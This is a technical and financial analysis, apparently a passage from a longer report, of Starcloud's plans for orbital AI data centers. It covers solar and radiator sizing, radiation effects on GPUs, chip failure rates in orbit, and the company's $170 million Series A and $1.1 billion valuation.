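Above the atmosphere, a surface facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts per square meter. The silicon cells in Starcloud's white paper turn 22 percent of this into electricity, or 299 watts. Most of the rest becomes heat in the solar panel, which radiates it from its own two faces, so the chips' cooling system doesn't have to deal with it. The area an operator needs is:

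Solar area = power ÷ (sunlight × efficiency)

By this formula, each satellite due in 2027 needs 27 square meters of solar cells to produce 8 kilowatts. Starcloud-3 needs 668 square meters, about two and a half tennis courts, to produce 200 kilowatts. In the white paper, Feilden and colleagues proposed an array of about 4 km by 4 km for 5 gigawatts, with cells covering 90 percent of it. The formula gives about 4.3 gigawatts for that array.

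Real arrays have to be larger than the formula suggests. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a paper from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates the losses for a satellite in near-constant sunlight. For every kilowatt that reaches the computers, the satellite needs 1.25 kilowatts in total, because pumps, radios, steering and voltage conversion also use power. Losses in the wiring and power electronics raise the amount the panels must generate to 1.36 kilowatts, and recharging batteries raises it to 1.44. The panels also lose about 15 percent of their output as they age, so they have to start at 1.69 kilowatts. At 300 watts per square meter, that takes 5.6 square meters of panel, which catches 7.7 kilowatts of sunlight for each kilowatt of computing.

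On these assumptions, delivering 8 kilowatts to the computers takes 45 square meters, and delivering 200 takes about 1,130.

Turyshev's main example leaves out battery weight, which is reasonable only if the satellite hardly ever enters the Earth's shadow. A dawn-dusk orbit at the 600 to 850 km that Starcloud plans for its constellation passes through the shadow for some weeks around one solstice. His eclipse formula gives a longest pass of about 21 minutes per orbit at 600 km and 16 minutes at 850 km. Running the computers through a 21-minute pass would take roughly 3 to 5 kg of batteries per kilowatt. An operator could save that weight by pausing jobs in the shadow, if customers accepted the interruptions.

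Another way to save it is to fly higher. In *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025) chose an altitude of about 1,600 km, where a dawn-dusk orbit stays in sunlight all year, though the chips receive more radiation there.

### Why the cold of space doesn't help much

In a vacuum, a radiator can lose heat only as fast as it can emit infrared light, and the Stefan-Boltzmann law sets that rate:

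Radiated power = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × area × (T⁴ − surroundings⁴)

Emissivity measures, from 0 to 1, how well a surface radiates heat. The area includes both faces of a panel if both have a view of space. Temperatures are in kelvins, which are degrees Celsius plus 273.

The temperature of space affects only the last term, the heat the panel absorbs from its surroundings. Deep space is at 2.7 kelvins, so the panel absorbs almost no heat from it, about three millionths of a watt per square meter. A perfect surface at 20 °C emits 419 watts per square meter however cold space is.

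The International Space Station's radiator system sheds 70 kilowatts from 325 square meters and cost $340 million to $500 million, according to *To Boldly Go*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026). One rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips produces twice as much heat. But the station is a poor guide to what a data center needs, because its radiators, a 1990s design, run much colder than chips can. Forethought notes that the ammonia leaves them at about −40 °C, so the panels radiate little heat for their size.

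### Heat from the Sun and the Earth

The white paper's radiator is a flat panel at 20 °C with an emissivity of 0.92, and its two faces together emit 770 watts per square meter of panel. One face is in sunlight. Its coating reflects 91 percent of that light and absorbs the rest, which adds 123 watts per square meter. Feilden and colleagues subtract this and another 14 watts for heat from the Earth, which leaves a net 633 watts per square meter.

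The figure for the Earth is too low. A reader commenting on Forethought's report, which had used the same 633 watts, pointed out two mistakes. The Earth emits infrared, and a surface absorbs infrared as readily as it emits it, so the coating absorbs 92 percent of the Earth's infrared instead of 9 percent. Both faces of the panel also receive this radiation, but the calculation counted only one. With both corrections, the Earth adds about 125 watts and the panel sheds 522. One of the report's researchers agreed about the absorption and estimated that the lower figure would raise the total cost of an orbital data center by about 1 percent.

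The table shows what this does to the size of the radiator. The absorbed heat is the same at either temperature.

| Panel | For 8 kW | For 200 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Solar array, 22% efficient, no other losses | 27 m² | 668 m² |
| Radiator at 20 °C, ignoring absorbed heat | 10 m² | 260 m² |
| Radiator at 60 °C, ignoring absorbed heat | 6 m² | 156 m² |
| Radiator at 20 °C, with absorbed heat | 15 m² | 383 m² |
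| Radiator at 60 °C, with absorbed heat | 8 m² | 193 m² |

Heating a radiator from 20 to 60 °C raises its temperature by only 14 percent in kelvins, but it emits 67 percent more heat because emission rises with the fourth power of temperature. The heat it absorbs doesn't increase, so the hotter radiator needs only half the area.

The 522-watt figure is for an altitude of 550 km. Radiators would work slightly better in Starcloud's planned orbits, which are higher, because the Earth would fill less of their view. The Forethought researcher also suggested turning the radiators edge-on to the Sun, which would raise the figure to about 650 watts at 675 km. The commenter doubted that this would help, because the radiators would then face the backs of hot solar panels. The white paper's design instead puts the radiators in line with the solar arrays, which leaves one face in sunlight.

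None of these figures accounts for aging. Reflective coatings darken in orbit, and if this one absorbed 18 percent of sunlight instead of 9, the panel at 20 °C would shed only about 380 watts per square meter.

### How hot the radiator can run

A pumped loop carries heat from the chips to the radiator. Liquid warms up in a cold plate, a metal block pressed against each chip, then cools in tubes in the radiator panel and returns. In the white paper's design, liquid enters the radiator at 35 °C and leaves at 5 °C. Carrying 200 kilowatts with that 30-degree drop takes about 1.6 kg of water per second. A smaller drop would keep the whole panel closer to 35 °C, so it would emit more heat, but a 10-degree drop would need three times the flow, and pumping power rises faster than flow. The white paper proposes letting the coolant boil at the chips and condense in the radiator where practical. Boiling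 absorbs far more heat per kilogram, so the pumps move less liquid, but Turyshev warns that such loops are more complex and harder to recover after a fault.

A larger radiator is also more likely to be hit by small debris. If a radiator for an 8-kilowatt satellite had a 90 percent chance of getting through its mission without a puncture, a radiator 25 times as large for a 200-kilowatt satellite would have a 7 percent chance. Designers therefore have to divide large radiators into sections that valves can shut off, which adds weight.

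The chips limit how hot the coolant loop can get. Heat flows only from hotter to colder, so the temperature drops at each step through the chip's packaging, the cold plate, the coolant and the panel. According to Forethought, modern GPUs slow themselves down at 83 to 85 °C and the coolant is 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip, so the coolant can't usefully exceed 40 to 60 °C.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) arrives at the same upper limit, about 60 °C, from different numbers. It assumes that the inside of Nvidia's recent Rubin GPU can reach 105 °C and that the coolant must be about 45 degrees cooler than the chip. The radiator in Turyshev's example runs at 77 °C, hotter than either estimate allows. At 60 °C, his radiator for a megawatt of computing would have to grow from 2,500 to about 3,250 square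 meters.

Running the chips close to their temperature limit also makes them less efficient, because hot transistors leak more current and need a higher voltage to work reliably. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU uses 0.213 joules per token (a word or piece of a word) with coolant at 45 °C and 0.274 joules at 60 °C, where it also runs 14 percent slower. The satellite then has to get rid of 29 percent more heat for the same amount of AI work, which more than cancels the benefit of a hotter radiator. By their estimates, a radiator at 60 °C would have to be about 7 percent larger than one at 45 °C to support the same output, and the solar array 29 percent larger. These results suggest that the best temperature for a radiator may be well below the highest one the chips can survive, but the exact numbers need testing because they are extrapolated from Nvidia's published operating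 point at 45 °C.

### Hot spots and heat pumps

Parts of a GPU can overheat even when its average temperature is acceptable. In data-center GPUs such as the H100, the processor sits beside stacks of memory chips, which tolerate less heat. *Space-CIM* (Mugdho, Hasan and Wang, 2026) simulated a GPU like Nvidia's A100, with six such stacks and a radiator able to shed 200 watts at 85 °C. Even when the package produced no more heat than the radiator could handle, the processor exceeded its 95 °C limit and warmed the memory past its 85 °C limit. Hot memory has to refresh its contents more often, which cuts the rate at which it can supply data to about 73 percent of normal. To stay within 200 watts, half its usual maximum, the GPU had to reduce its clock speed by more than half.

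In orbit, the remedy is cooler liquid, which requires a larger radiator. Mugdho and colleagues prefer a chip that does arithmetic inside its memory and spreads the heat evenly. In their simulations, it performed 10 to 40 times as many operations as the GPU when cooling was limited. But unlike an H100, it wouldn't run customers' existing software.

A heat pump, which works like a refrigerator, could in principle keep the chips cool and the radiator hot. The white paper mentions this as an option, but Forethought thinks it would not be worth the trouble, and the arithmetic supports that view. Lifting 200 kilowatts of heat from 20 to 60 °C would take at least 27 kilowatts of electricity, or about 55 with a pump half as efficient as the theoretical maximum. The radiator could be about 137 square meters smaller, even though it would also have to shed the pump's own heat, but the solar array would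 have to be 182 square meters larger.

### How the published radiators compare

The published designs differ widely in how much heat they expect a square meter of radiator to shed.

| Source | Temperature | Faces counted | Heat shed per m² | Area for 200 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feilden and colleagues | 20 °C | Two | 633 W | 316 m² |
| The same panel, as corrected in comments on Forethought's report | 20 °C | Two | 522 W | 383 m² |
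| Turyshev | 77 °C | One | 501 W | 399 m² |
| Gaalema and colleagues | 35 °C | One | 367 W | 545 m² |
| Bargatin and colleagues | Electronics at about 80 °C | Not stated | 333 W | 600 m² |
| Space Station, from Nishball and colleagues | Ammonia leaves at about −40 °C | Not stated | 215 W | 930 m² |
| Mugdho and colleagues | 85 °C | Not stated | 100 W | 2,000 m² |

Much of the spread comes from what each design includes. Turyshev counts only one face and subtracts 150 watts for absorbed heat. Gaalema and colleagues put solar cells on the front of their panel, so only the back can cool the chips. Mugdho and colleagues call their 100 watts conservative, and it is less than an eighth of what one well-coated face emits at 85 °C. The corrected 522 watts is a reasonable estimate for a new, clean panel at 20 °C, and a panel at 45 °C would radiate more.

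Starcloud plans to cool its next satellite with a pumped loop and an unfolding radiator, but it doesn't appear to have published the area, temperature or coolant of the radiators on Starcloud-2 or Starcloud-3. The white paper lists three ways to unfold the solar arrays (in a zigzag, by unrolling, or in stiff frames), but these were for the single large structure that the company has since dropped.

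SpaceNews quotes Johnston as saying the company has "an enormous amount of telemetry" on how powerful GPUs behave in space. This data should help engineers judge how hot the chips get, but not how well a pumped loop and a large radiator will work.

### A panel that does everything

Most proposals separate the satellite's main parts, with solar arrays on one side, computers in the middle and radiators on the other. Gaalema and colleagues instead combine all three in a panel 1.7 meters square and 6.4 mm thick that supplies one kilowatt to its own chips.

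Thin solar cells cover the front of the panel. A 4 mm gap behind them, open to the vacuum, keeps most of their heat away from the electronics. A computing module about the size of a large chocolate bar sits in the middle, attached to a flat, sealed chamber that covers the whole back of the panel. A little water inside the chamber boils where the module heats it. The vapor spreads out and condenses on the cooler parts of the back plate, releasing heat that the plate's outer surface radiates into space. A mesh draws the water back to the middle.

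This arrangement needs no pumps or long pipes. Heat travels less than about a meter, and the temperature falls by only 5 to 7 degrees between the chips and the radiator, compared with about 45 degrees between a Rubin GPU and its coolant. The radiator can therefore run at 35 °C while the chips stay near 41 °C, where they are faster and more efficient. The radiator is as large as the solar array, but it also supports the solar cells, so they don't need a separate frame. A puncture would probably disable one of about 16,000 panels.

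The full satellite would be a strip about 20 meters wide and 2.2 km long, weighing 150 tons and supplying about 16 megawatts. It would travel rolled around a hub inside a single Starship, then unroll as argon gas inflates the tubes along its edges. Copper wires would carry 100 gigabytes per second between neighboring panels, about 30 times the data rate of each laser terminal Starcloud has ordered from SpaceX.

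The design also has drawbacks. The cells have only one face open to space, so they run at about 66 °C even though some of their heat leaks through to the radiator behind them. They convert 27 percent of the sunlight, compared with 30 percent for the cooler cells in conventional designs. The proposed cells add a layer of perovskite, a newer solar material, to thin silicon. Nearly every component would have to be custom-made, including the chips. Starcloud can't copy the design using H100s or B200s, which each draw much of a kilowatt or more and come in packages designed for ordinary servers.

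At 112.5 kilowatts per ton, the satellite would weigh about 9 kg per kilowatt. The radiator accounts for 7 kg of that and contributes little of the saving. The solar cells add only 1.5 kg, compared with 17 kg in Turyshev's example, and the chips, their shielding and their wiring add less than 1 kg. Turyshev allows 3 to 20 kg per kilowatt just for packaging the computers and moving their heat on a 100-kilowatt satellite. Whether this design is realistic therefore depends mainly on the very low figures for the solar cells and for the chips, shielding and wiring.

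### Mass per kilowatt

The launch bill depends on mass per kilowatt, which is 15 kg for Starcloud-3 on Johnston's figures of 3 tons and 200 kilowatts.

Turyshev's range is 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. In his main example, the solar arrays take 16.9 kg per kilowatt and the radiators 12.5. The frame, propulsion, electronics, shielding and everything else add between 5 and 30. He bases these figures on an array that produces 100 watts per kilogram and a radiator that weighs 5 kg per square meter. With the lightest arrays and radiators in the ranges he gives, and his other assumptions unchanged, those two parts alone come to about 15 kg per kilowatt, which would leave Starcloud-3 no mass for the rest of the satellite or its GPUs.

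A 3-ton satellite built from the best available parts has much the same difficulty. The newest solar arrays on the Space Station produce about 61.5 watts per kilogram, according to Gaalema and colleagues, so 200 kilowatts of them would weigh 3.3 tons. The lightest arrays in Turyshev's range produce 165 watts per kilogram and would weigh 1.2 tons. The white paper's figure of more than 1,000 is for bare cells without a frame, hinges or wiring.

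The radiator would weigh 15 tons at the Space Station's 13 watts per kilogram. NASA's ground tests of carbon-composite panels imply about 90 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the weight to 2.2 tons. Forethought estimates that new designs could reach 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, or 0.6 to 1.2 tons, but nobody has flown one on the scale a data center needs.

The lightest array plus a radiator in Forethought's range would weigh 1.8 to 2.4 tons, leaving 3 to 6 kg per kilowatt for everything else. Batteries to keep the computers running through the longest eclipses at 600 km might use up most of that.

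Other independent estimates of mass per kilowatt are close to Turyshev's. Forethought expects 1,095 Starship launches to deliver about 4 gigawatts, which implies 41 kg per kilowatt at 150 tons a launch. Nishball and colleagues put the launch cost of a 30.5-kilowatt satellite in 2026 at $1.6 million. At the $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram they give for today's Falcon 9, the satellite would weigh roughly a ton, or about 33 kg per kilowatt.

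| Satellite or design | Mass per kilowatt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | 60 kg | Flown; uses its one-kilowatt peak, which it can't sustain |
| Turyshev | 34–59 kg | Engineering model |
| Forethought | About 41 kg | Implied by its launch forecast |
| Nishball and colleagues | 29–37 kg | Implied by their launch cost |
| Starcloud-3 | 15 kg | Johnston's stated figures |
| Gaalema and colleagues | 9 kg | Concept with custom parts throughout |
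| Bargatin and colleagues | 5 kg | Concept; one computing unit on a long tether |

The lowest figure depends on even lighter parts than the combined panel does. Bargatin and colleagues give each 2-kilowatt unit a 5 kg radiator, which is 400 watts per kilogram, better than Forethought's most optimistic estimate. Their solar panels are thin plastic discs that weigh 2 kg in total, including the frames and power electronics. SpaceX is also aiming well below 15 kg per kilowatt. Gaalema and colleagues give its goal as 100 to 150 kilowatts per ton, or 7 to 10 kg per kilowatt.

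Starcloud-3's figure may also be less ambitious than it looks, because Johnston's 200 kilowatts could be the output of its solar panels when new. On Turyshev's assumptions, about 118 kilowatts of that would reach the computers by the end of the satellite's life. Its mass per kilowatt of computing would then be about 25 kg, still below Turyshev's range but much closer to what the other independent estimates imply.

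## Radiation, launch damage and hardware that cannot be repaired

The mass-per-kilowatt figures are based on every chip working. Chips in orbit must survive a rocket launch and then years of radiation that the atmosphere would block on the ground, and no technician can replace the ones that fail.

### Slow damage and sudden errors

Radiation in low Earth orbit consists mostly of protons trapped in Earth's magnetic field, particles from solar eruptions, and cosmic rays, which are fast atomic nuclei from outside the solar system. As these particles pass through a chip, they leave electric charge in its insulating layers. The charge builds up over the years until transistors leak current or stop switching properly. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads. One rad is 0.01 joules of energy absorbed per kilogram of material, and a krad is 1,000 rads.

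A single particle can also cause an immediate fault. The charge it leaves along its track may flip a stored 0 to a 1, or freeze part of the chip until it restarts. It can also cause a latchup, in which current flows along a path that should not conduct. The chip may burn out unless a protective circuit quickly cuts the power.

The radiation dose depends on the orbit and the shielding. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for orbital data centers, and estimates a dose of about 150 rads a year behind 10 mm of aluminum, or 750 rads in five years. Its example satellites fly in a dawn-dusk orbit at 650 km. At the 1,600 km that Bargatin and colleagues chose, the dose is about 1,000 rads a year, nearly seven times as much, even behind 20 mm of water and aluminum. Starcloud's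 planned orbits, at 600 to 850 km, are much closer to Google's.

### Google's proton test

Google tested a Trillium, one of the AI chips it designs for its own data centers, together with the server that controls it. The team ran the chip at full power and aimed a beam of 67 MeV protons at it. Some test programs stressed the chip's memory, others stressed its arithmetic, and one ran a complete AI model.

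The stacked memory beside the processor was the part most sensitive to accumulated dose, and began to behave irregularly at 2 krad, almost three times the expected five-year dose. Everything else kept working up to 15 krad, the highest dose tested, although the team exposed only one chip to that much. A satellite receiving 150 rads a year would take 13 years to reach 2 krad, while one at 1,600 km would take two years.

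Sudden errors were much more common. The table converts Google's measurements into the average time between errors for a chip that runs continuously and receives 150 rads a year.

| Event | Dose per event | Average time between events |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | 14.4–20 rads | 5–7 weeks |
| Memory error that the chip detects but can't correct | 44 rads | 3.5 months |
| Crash caused by the server's memory | 400 rads | 2.7 years |
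| Crash caused by the server's processor | 450 rads | 3 years |
| Crash of the AI chip itself | 5 krad | 33 years |

At one inference per second, about one answer in 3 million would be affected. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this is probably acceptable, but they are less sure about training. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would produce a silent error about every six minutes, and a wrong number on one chip can spread to the rest when the chips exchange results.

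The test used only protons. Cosmic rays include heavier nuclei, which deposit more energy along their tracks and are more likely to cause latchup, so the test provides little evidence about that risk. The results may not apply to newer chips either. Transistors became less sensitive to single particles as they shrank, but according to the paper, this trend stops beyond the 5-nanometer generation of chips.

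### Tests of Nvidia chips

*Where Linux Breaks Under Radiation* (2025) cites proton-beam tests by NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center on two of Nvidia's small Jetson modules, the TX1 and TX2. Bargatin and colleagues cite NASA tests of commercial GPUs in which none failed permanently at up to 6 krad, though radiation periodically forced resets and reboots. That is encouraging for data-center GPUs, but Jetsons are an imperfect substitute for an H100 because they lack the stacked memory that was the weak point in Google's test.

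Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud had completed its own radiation tests, two rounds with protons in Knoxville and one with heavy ions at Brookhaven National Laboratory. He said 24 hours in a beam can simulate five years of radiation in orbit. When the interviewers asked whether anything had surprised him, he said a few things had, but that they were "like our core IP". The company doesn't appear to have published any dose limits or error rates.

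Starcloud has published little data from orbit. Johnston has said that the H100 on Starcloud-1 had not needed a restart, but the chip probably runs for only about two hours a day, which adds up to 15 days over six months. On the ground, an H100 has an error that requires a reset about every 50 days, according to *Keeping 20k GPUs healthy* by the pseudonymous engineer thundergolfer. At that rate, an H100 on the ground would run for 15 days without a reset about three times in four.

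### The GPU that failed during launch

The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation* mentions the failure of Starcloud-1's A6000 in one sentence without giving a cause, and Starcloud doesn't appear to have explained it.

Vibration is a likely cause of launch damage. A rocket shakes its payload over a wide range of frequencies, and a circuit board bends most at its resonant frequencies. The bending strains the solder joints under large chips and can loosen connectors and memory modules. Servers normally travel in padded crates and then stand still, so their makers have little reason to design for such vibration. Satellite builders stiffen the boards, glue down heavy parts and test the assembly on a shaking table, which adds weight or time.

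Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, warns that launch can leave hidden faults in solder and connectors that appear only after the operator starts using the equipment. Repeated heating and cooling then makes cracks grow. Starcloud-1 goes through about 15 of these cycles a day as it passes in and out of sunlight, but a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit would go through far fewer.

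Five GPUs are too small a sample to give a useful failure rate. One failure among them is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 72 percent.

### What protection costs

Chipmakers can build processors that resist radiation, and SpaceX uses some in its Starlink satellites. But *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for orbital data centers because they are expensive, slower than ordinary chips and several manufacturing generations behind. Nvidia announced a space-rated GPU platform, the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, in March 2026, according to Forethought. Until such products are available and proven, operators have to protect ordinary chips.

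Aluminum shielding 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square meter. If Starcloud-3's servers fit into a 2 by 1 by 1 meter box, covering it would take 270 kg of shielding, or 9 percent of the satellite's planned 3 tons. That is 1.35 kg per kilowatt, compared with 1 kg in Starcloud's white paper. The same thickness around a 30 cm cube holding a single GPU would weigh about 15 kg. Coolant and structural parts also block some radiation, so an operator needs less dedicated shielding.

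Shielding works better against accumulated dose than against sudden errors. A 67 MeV proton can travel through about 18 mm of aluminum, so the 10 mm shield stops only slower protons. Many cosmic rays would get through even a much thicker shield.

Error-correcting memory needs comparatively little extra hardware. A common version stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two. The satellite can also regularly scan its memory and fix single errors before a second one strikes the same group of bits. Data-center GPUs already have error correction, but it mainly protects stored data. Google found that most silent errors came from the chip's logic and its small internal memory.

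The satellite can catch arithmetic errors by doing a calculation twice and comparing the results. This halves its useful output, which would raise Starcloud-3's effective mass from 15 to 30 kg per kilowatt. Doing the calculation three times and taking the majority result would raise it to 45. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) therefore recommends repeating only critical calculations, checking other outputs for implausible values, and adding more protection in the parts of an orbit where radiation is worse.

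Long jobs also need checkpoints, which are saved states from which the job can restart. Frequent saving takes time, but infrequent saving means repeating more work after a failure. Turyshev gives a standard approximation for the best interval:

Checkpoint interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

At Google's rate of uncorrectable memory errors, a job running on 200 chips would stop about every 13 hours. If saving its progress took one minute and restarting took five, saving about every 40 minutes would lose the least time, about 6 percent. That would be tolerable on one satellite, but the same job on 10,000 chips would stop every 15 minutes and spend most of its time saving and recovering.

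Johnston thinks AI work needs less protection than other computing. He told Sequoia Capital that a chatbot gives a different poem each time anyway, so most bit flips don't affect the quality. This is often true, but it depends on which bit flips. In a 16-bit number format common in AI, flipping the last bit of 0.01 changes it by less than 1 percent. Flipping the first bit of its exponent changes 0.01 to more than a trillion trillion trillion, which could ruin the answer. If that number is one of the model's stored parameters, the error will affect every later answer until the satellite corrects it or reloads the model. A plausible answer is also not enough for customers looking for ships in radar images.

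### Five years without repair

On the ground, technicians replace failed GPUs. Meta reported in 2024 that during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faulty GPU memory another 72. That is about 9 interruptions a year per 100 GPUs, close to the 9 percent annual loss that Forethought assumes for orbit.

If every interruption were a permanent failure, the share of chips left after five years would be:

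0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.62

So 62 percent would still work, and an operator that wanted full capacity at the end would have to launch 1.6 times as many chips as it needed. But many faults disappear after a reset, so 9 percent is probably too high for permanent failures on the ground. Radiation, launch damage and repeated heating could increase the rate in orbit. The table shows how the result changes with the failure rate.

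| Chips failing each year | Still working after five years | Average working over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 93% |
| 9% | 62% | 80% |
| 9.9% | 59% | 78% |
| 19% | 35% | 62% |

The last two rows show two readings of Johnston's warning that a failure rate 10 percent higher than on Earth would wipe out the savings from cheaper energy. If he meant a rise from 9 to 9.9 percent, the satellite would do only about 2 percent less computing over its life, much less than the saving claimed in the white paper, which was worth about 16 percent of the chip bill. If he meant a rise of ten percentage points, to 19 percent, the satellite would do 22 percent less computing, enough to cancel that saving.

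These averages assume that the surviving chips remain useful. Large models often run on groups of eight linked GPUs, and at a 9 percent annual failure rate only about 2 percent of those groups would still be complete after five years. The operator's software would have to move work onto smaller groups or combine survivors from different servers, if the connections allowed it. Fewer working chips also need less power, so the solar panels' gradual loss of output would matter less.

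Failures in other parts can also disable working chips. In Turyshev's example, a 25 kg computing module drawing 5 kilowatts warms by 0.4 °C per second when its coolant stops flowing, so it uses up a 25 °C margin in about a minute. If 3 percent of satellites also failed completely each year, 54 percent of chips would be left after five years instead of 62 percent.

### Spare parts or disposable satellites

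Starcloud's answer is to test the chips thoroughly, carry backups for critical systems, and replace whole satellites, much as SpaceX does with Starlink. Johnston said about 30 percent of the company's engineering time goes into making chips reliable in space, and most of the rest into cooling. He thinks the satellites might run beyond their planned five or six years because their energy costs nothing after launch. Google's researchers call spare chips the simplest solution.

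Turyshev instead designed a one-megawatt cluster that robots could repair. It has ten working satellites of 100 kilowatts each, one spare satellite, and about 200 replaceable computing modules. For planning, he assumes 0.12 permanent failures per module each year, which is not a measured rate. At that rate, 55 percent of the modules would still work after five years without replacements.

Robots would make about 70 unplanned replacements a year, including 24 computing modules and 21 storage modules. They would also make 323 to 349 planned ones, mostly to install newer equipment or replace aging parts. The work would take 560 to 700 robot-hours a year. If the robots completed 99 percent of the jobs without outside help, about four a year would still need it. Robots have serviced equipment in orbit before, but never at this rate.

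Turyshev found that replacing his 5-ton satellites every four years would require 12.5 tons of launches a year per megawatt, ten times as much as replacing only the computing modules. A repairable cluster would also need other parts, packaging, supplies and replacements for occasional lost satellites, bringing its total to 5.3 to 9 tons a year. The cluster would weigh 50 to 75 kg per kilowatt.

Disposal would look much better if Starcloud-3 really weighed only 15 kg per kilowatt. Replacing a megawatt of these satellites every five years would then mean launching 3 tons a year, less than the supplies for Turyshev's repairable cluster. The figure would be only 5 tons at 25 kg per kilowatt, and about 8 tons at Forethought's 41 kg, near the top of Turyshev's range. This comparison covers only launch mass, and disposal also wastes solar panels and radiators that might last much longer than the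 chips.

Starcloud will need a large fleet to show that its satellites are reliable enough for this approach. Turyshev suggests that no more than 1 to 3 percent of 100-kilowatt satellites should fail completely each year. Demonstrating a rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 satellite-years without a loss, and Starcloud had accumulated just over one satellite-year by December 2026.

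## March 2026: who invested $170 million, on what terms and why

When Starcloud announced its Series A on 30 March 2026, it had 13 employees and one satellite, which had spent less than five months in orbit. The $170 million came in two parts. Benchmark led the first, with EQT Ventures taking part, and the two firms co-led the second. Starcloud has not published the size or date of either.

The other investors were NFX, Nebular, Y Combinator, Adjacent, 776 Ventures, FUSE, Manhattan West and Monolith Power Systems (probably Monolithic Power Systems, a maker of power-supply chips in nearby Kirkland). Individual investors included Stephen Wilson, a retired general and former vice chief of staff of the US Air Force; Dennis Muilenburg, a former chief executive of Boeing; and Kevin Johnson, a former chief executive of Starbucks.

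Some reports, including Payload's *Starcloud Raises $170M Series A at $1.1B Valuation*, also list Macquarie Capital as an investor. Starcloud later replaced its press release, and the corrected list omits Macquarie. Via Satellite's *Starcloud Raises $170M to Fund Orbital Data Center Plans* carries a note that the correction removed an unnamed investor, apparently Macquarie.

Benchmark partner Chetan Puttagunta joined Starcloud's board. Starcloud was Benchmark's first space investment, according to Summify. EQT invested through its venture arm and lists Starcloud among that arm's holdings. The release emphasizes EQT's overall size, with more than $100 billion under management and over 70 data centers, but the deal doesn't commit those data centers to buying anything from Starcloud.

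Starcloud had already raised $34 million, so its total is slightly more than the $200 million given in the release. Reuters reporter Sriram noted that the earlier investors included In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital firm.

### What the money is for

According to the release, the money will go toward designing and building Starcloud-3, opening a factory, hiring, and buying future launches. Johnston told Payload that the company would grow to as many as 50 people by the end of the year. The factory is a 3,000-square-meter building in Woodinville, near Redmond, according to SpaceNews' *Starcloud achieves unicorn status with $170 million raise for orbital data centers*. An outside manufacturer built the body of Starcloud-1, but Johnston said Starcloud had to make the new satellites itself "because the cost equation is brutal".

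Johnston said that hosted payloads (equipment that other organizations pay to fly) cover the whole cost of developing Starcloud-2. If he is right, Starcloud-2 needs little of this money. He said the company could "basically tread water" by launching similar satellites on Falcon 9 until Starship was ready.

The round is large for a startup but small for a data center operator. One Starship carrying 50 Starcloud-3 satellites would hold about 10 megawatts of computing, or roughly 10,000 GPUs. At $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost $250 million. Starcloud wants customers to pay for them. "We'll offer a box that has power, cooling, and connectivity," Johnston said in an interview quoted by Quartz (2026). Unless customers supplied their own chips, the company would have to raise more money to fill its first Starship.

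### What a $1.1 billion valuation means

The $1.1 billion is a post-money valuation, meaning that it includes the new investment, as The Information confirmed. The investors therefore valued the company at $930 million before their money arrived. If they all paid the same price per share, their stake is:

$170 million ÷ $1,100 million = 15.5 percent

The investors' combined stake is uncertain because the round had two tranches, and investors often pay a lower price per share in the first. In a hypothetical case, a first tranche of $70 million at a post-money valuation of $500 million would have bought 14 percent of the company. A second tranche of $100 million at $1.1 billion would have bought 9.1 percent and diluted the first stake to 12.7 percent. Together the investors would own nearly 22 percent, although the announced figures would be the same.

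The $1.1 billion valuation also counts every share at the price investors paid in the round. Venture investors usually get preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and employees receive anything if the company sells for a low price. Starcloud hasn't published such terms. If its investors have them, the ordinary shares are worth less than the round's price, and the company is worth less than $1.1 billion.

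Even so, Starcloud's valuation rose more than 27-fold in about 15 months, from the $40 million set by seed investors in late 2024 to $1.1 billion.

### The "fastest unicorn" claim

Starcloud says it became a unicorn, a private startup valued at $1 billion or more, 17 months after its Y Combinator demo day, when startups in the program present to investors. It says no other company in Y Combinator's history has done so faster, and Y Combinator (2026) repeats the claim in its company directory.

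The demo day for Starcloud's group took place on 25 and 26 September 2024, according to Founders Pack. Seventeen months later was late February 2026, but the raise was announced after 18 months. The Next Web says the round closed at 17 months, which would explain the difference. The announcement came 26 months after the company was founded in January 2024.

The previous record holder seems to have been Legora, which makes AI software for lawyers. Product Market Fit Show's *He got rejected from YC* calls it the fastest. Its YC batch's demo day began on 3 April 2024 (Tan, 2024, *Meet the YC Winter 2024 Batch*), and it raised money at a $1.8 billion valuation about 18 months later, in October 2025. The two companies are almost level by announcement date. Starcloud may well hold the record by closing date, but only by weeks.

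Puttagunta also led Benchmark's investment in Legora, according to GTMnow's *How Benchmark Invests & What to Know on GTM*. Legora's annualized revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million in 18 months, while Starcloud had not disclosed any revenue.

### Why the investors bought

Puttagunta's main argument is that demand for computing will outgrow what anyone can build on the ground. He said in the release that AI infrastructure was in "the early innings of a decades-long buildout". According to GTMnow's summary of a later interview, he said there is a hard limit on how many data centers the United States can build. He also praised Starcloud for its work on power and cooling and for how little it had spent.

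The power shortage is a good reason to expect demand for any new source of capacity, but a weaker reason to choose Starcloud. Its customers need power now, and it doesn't expect to fly on Starship before 2028.

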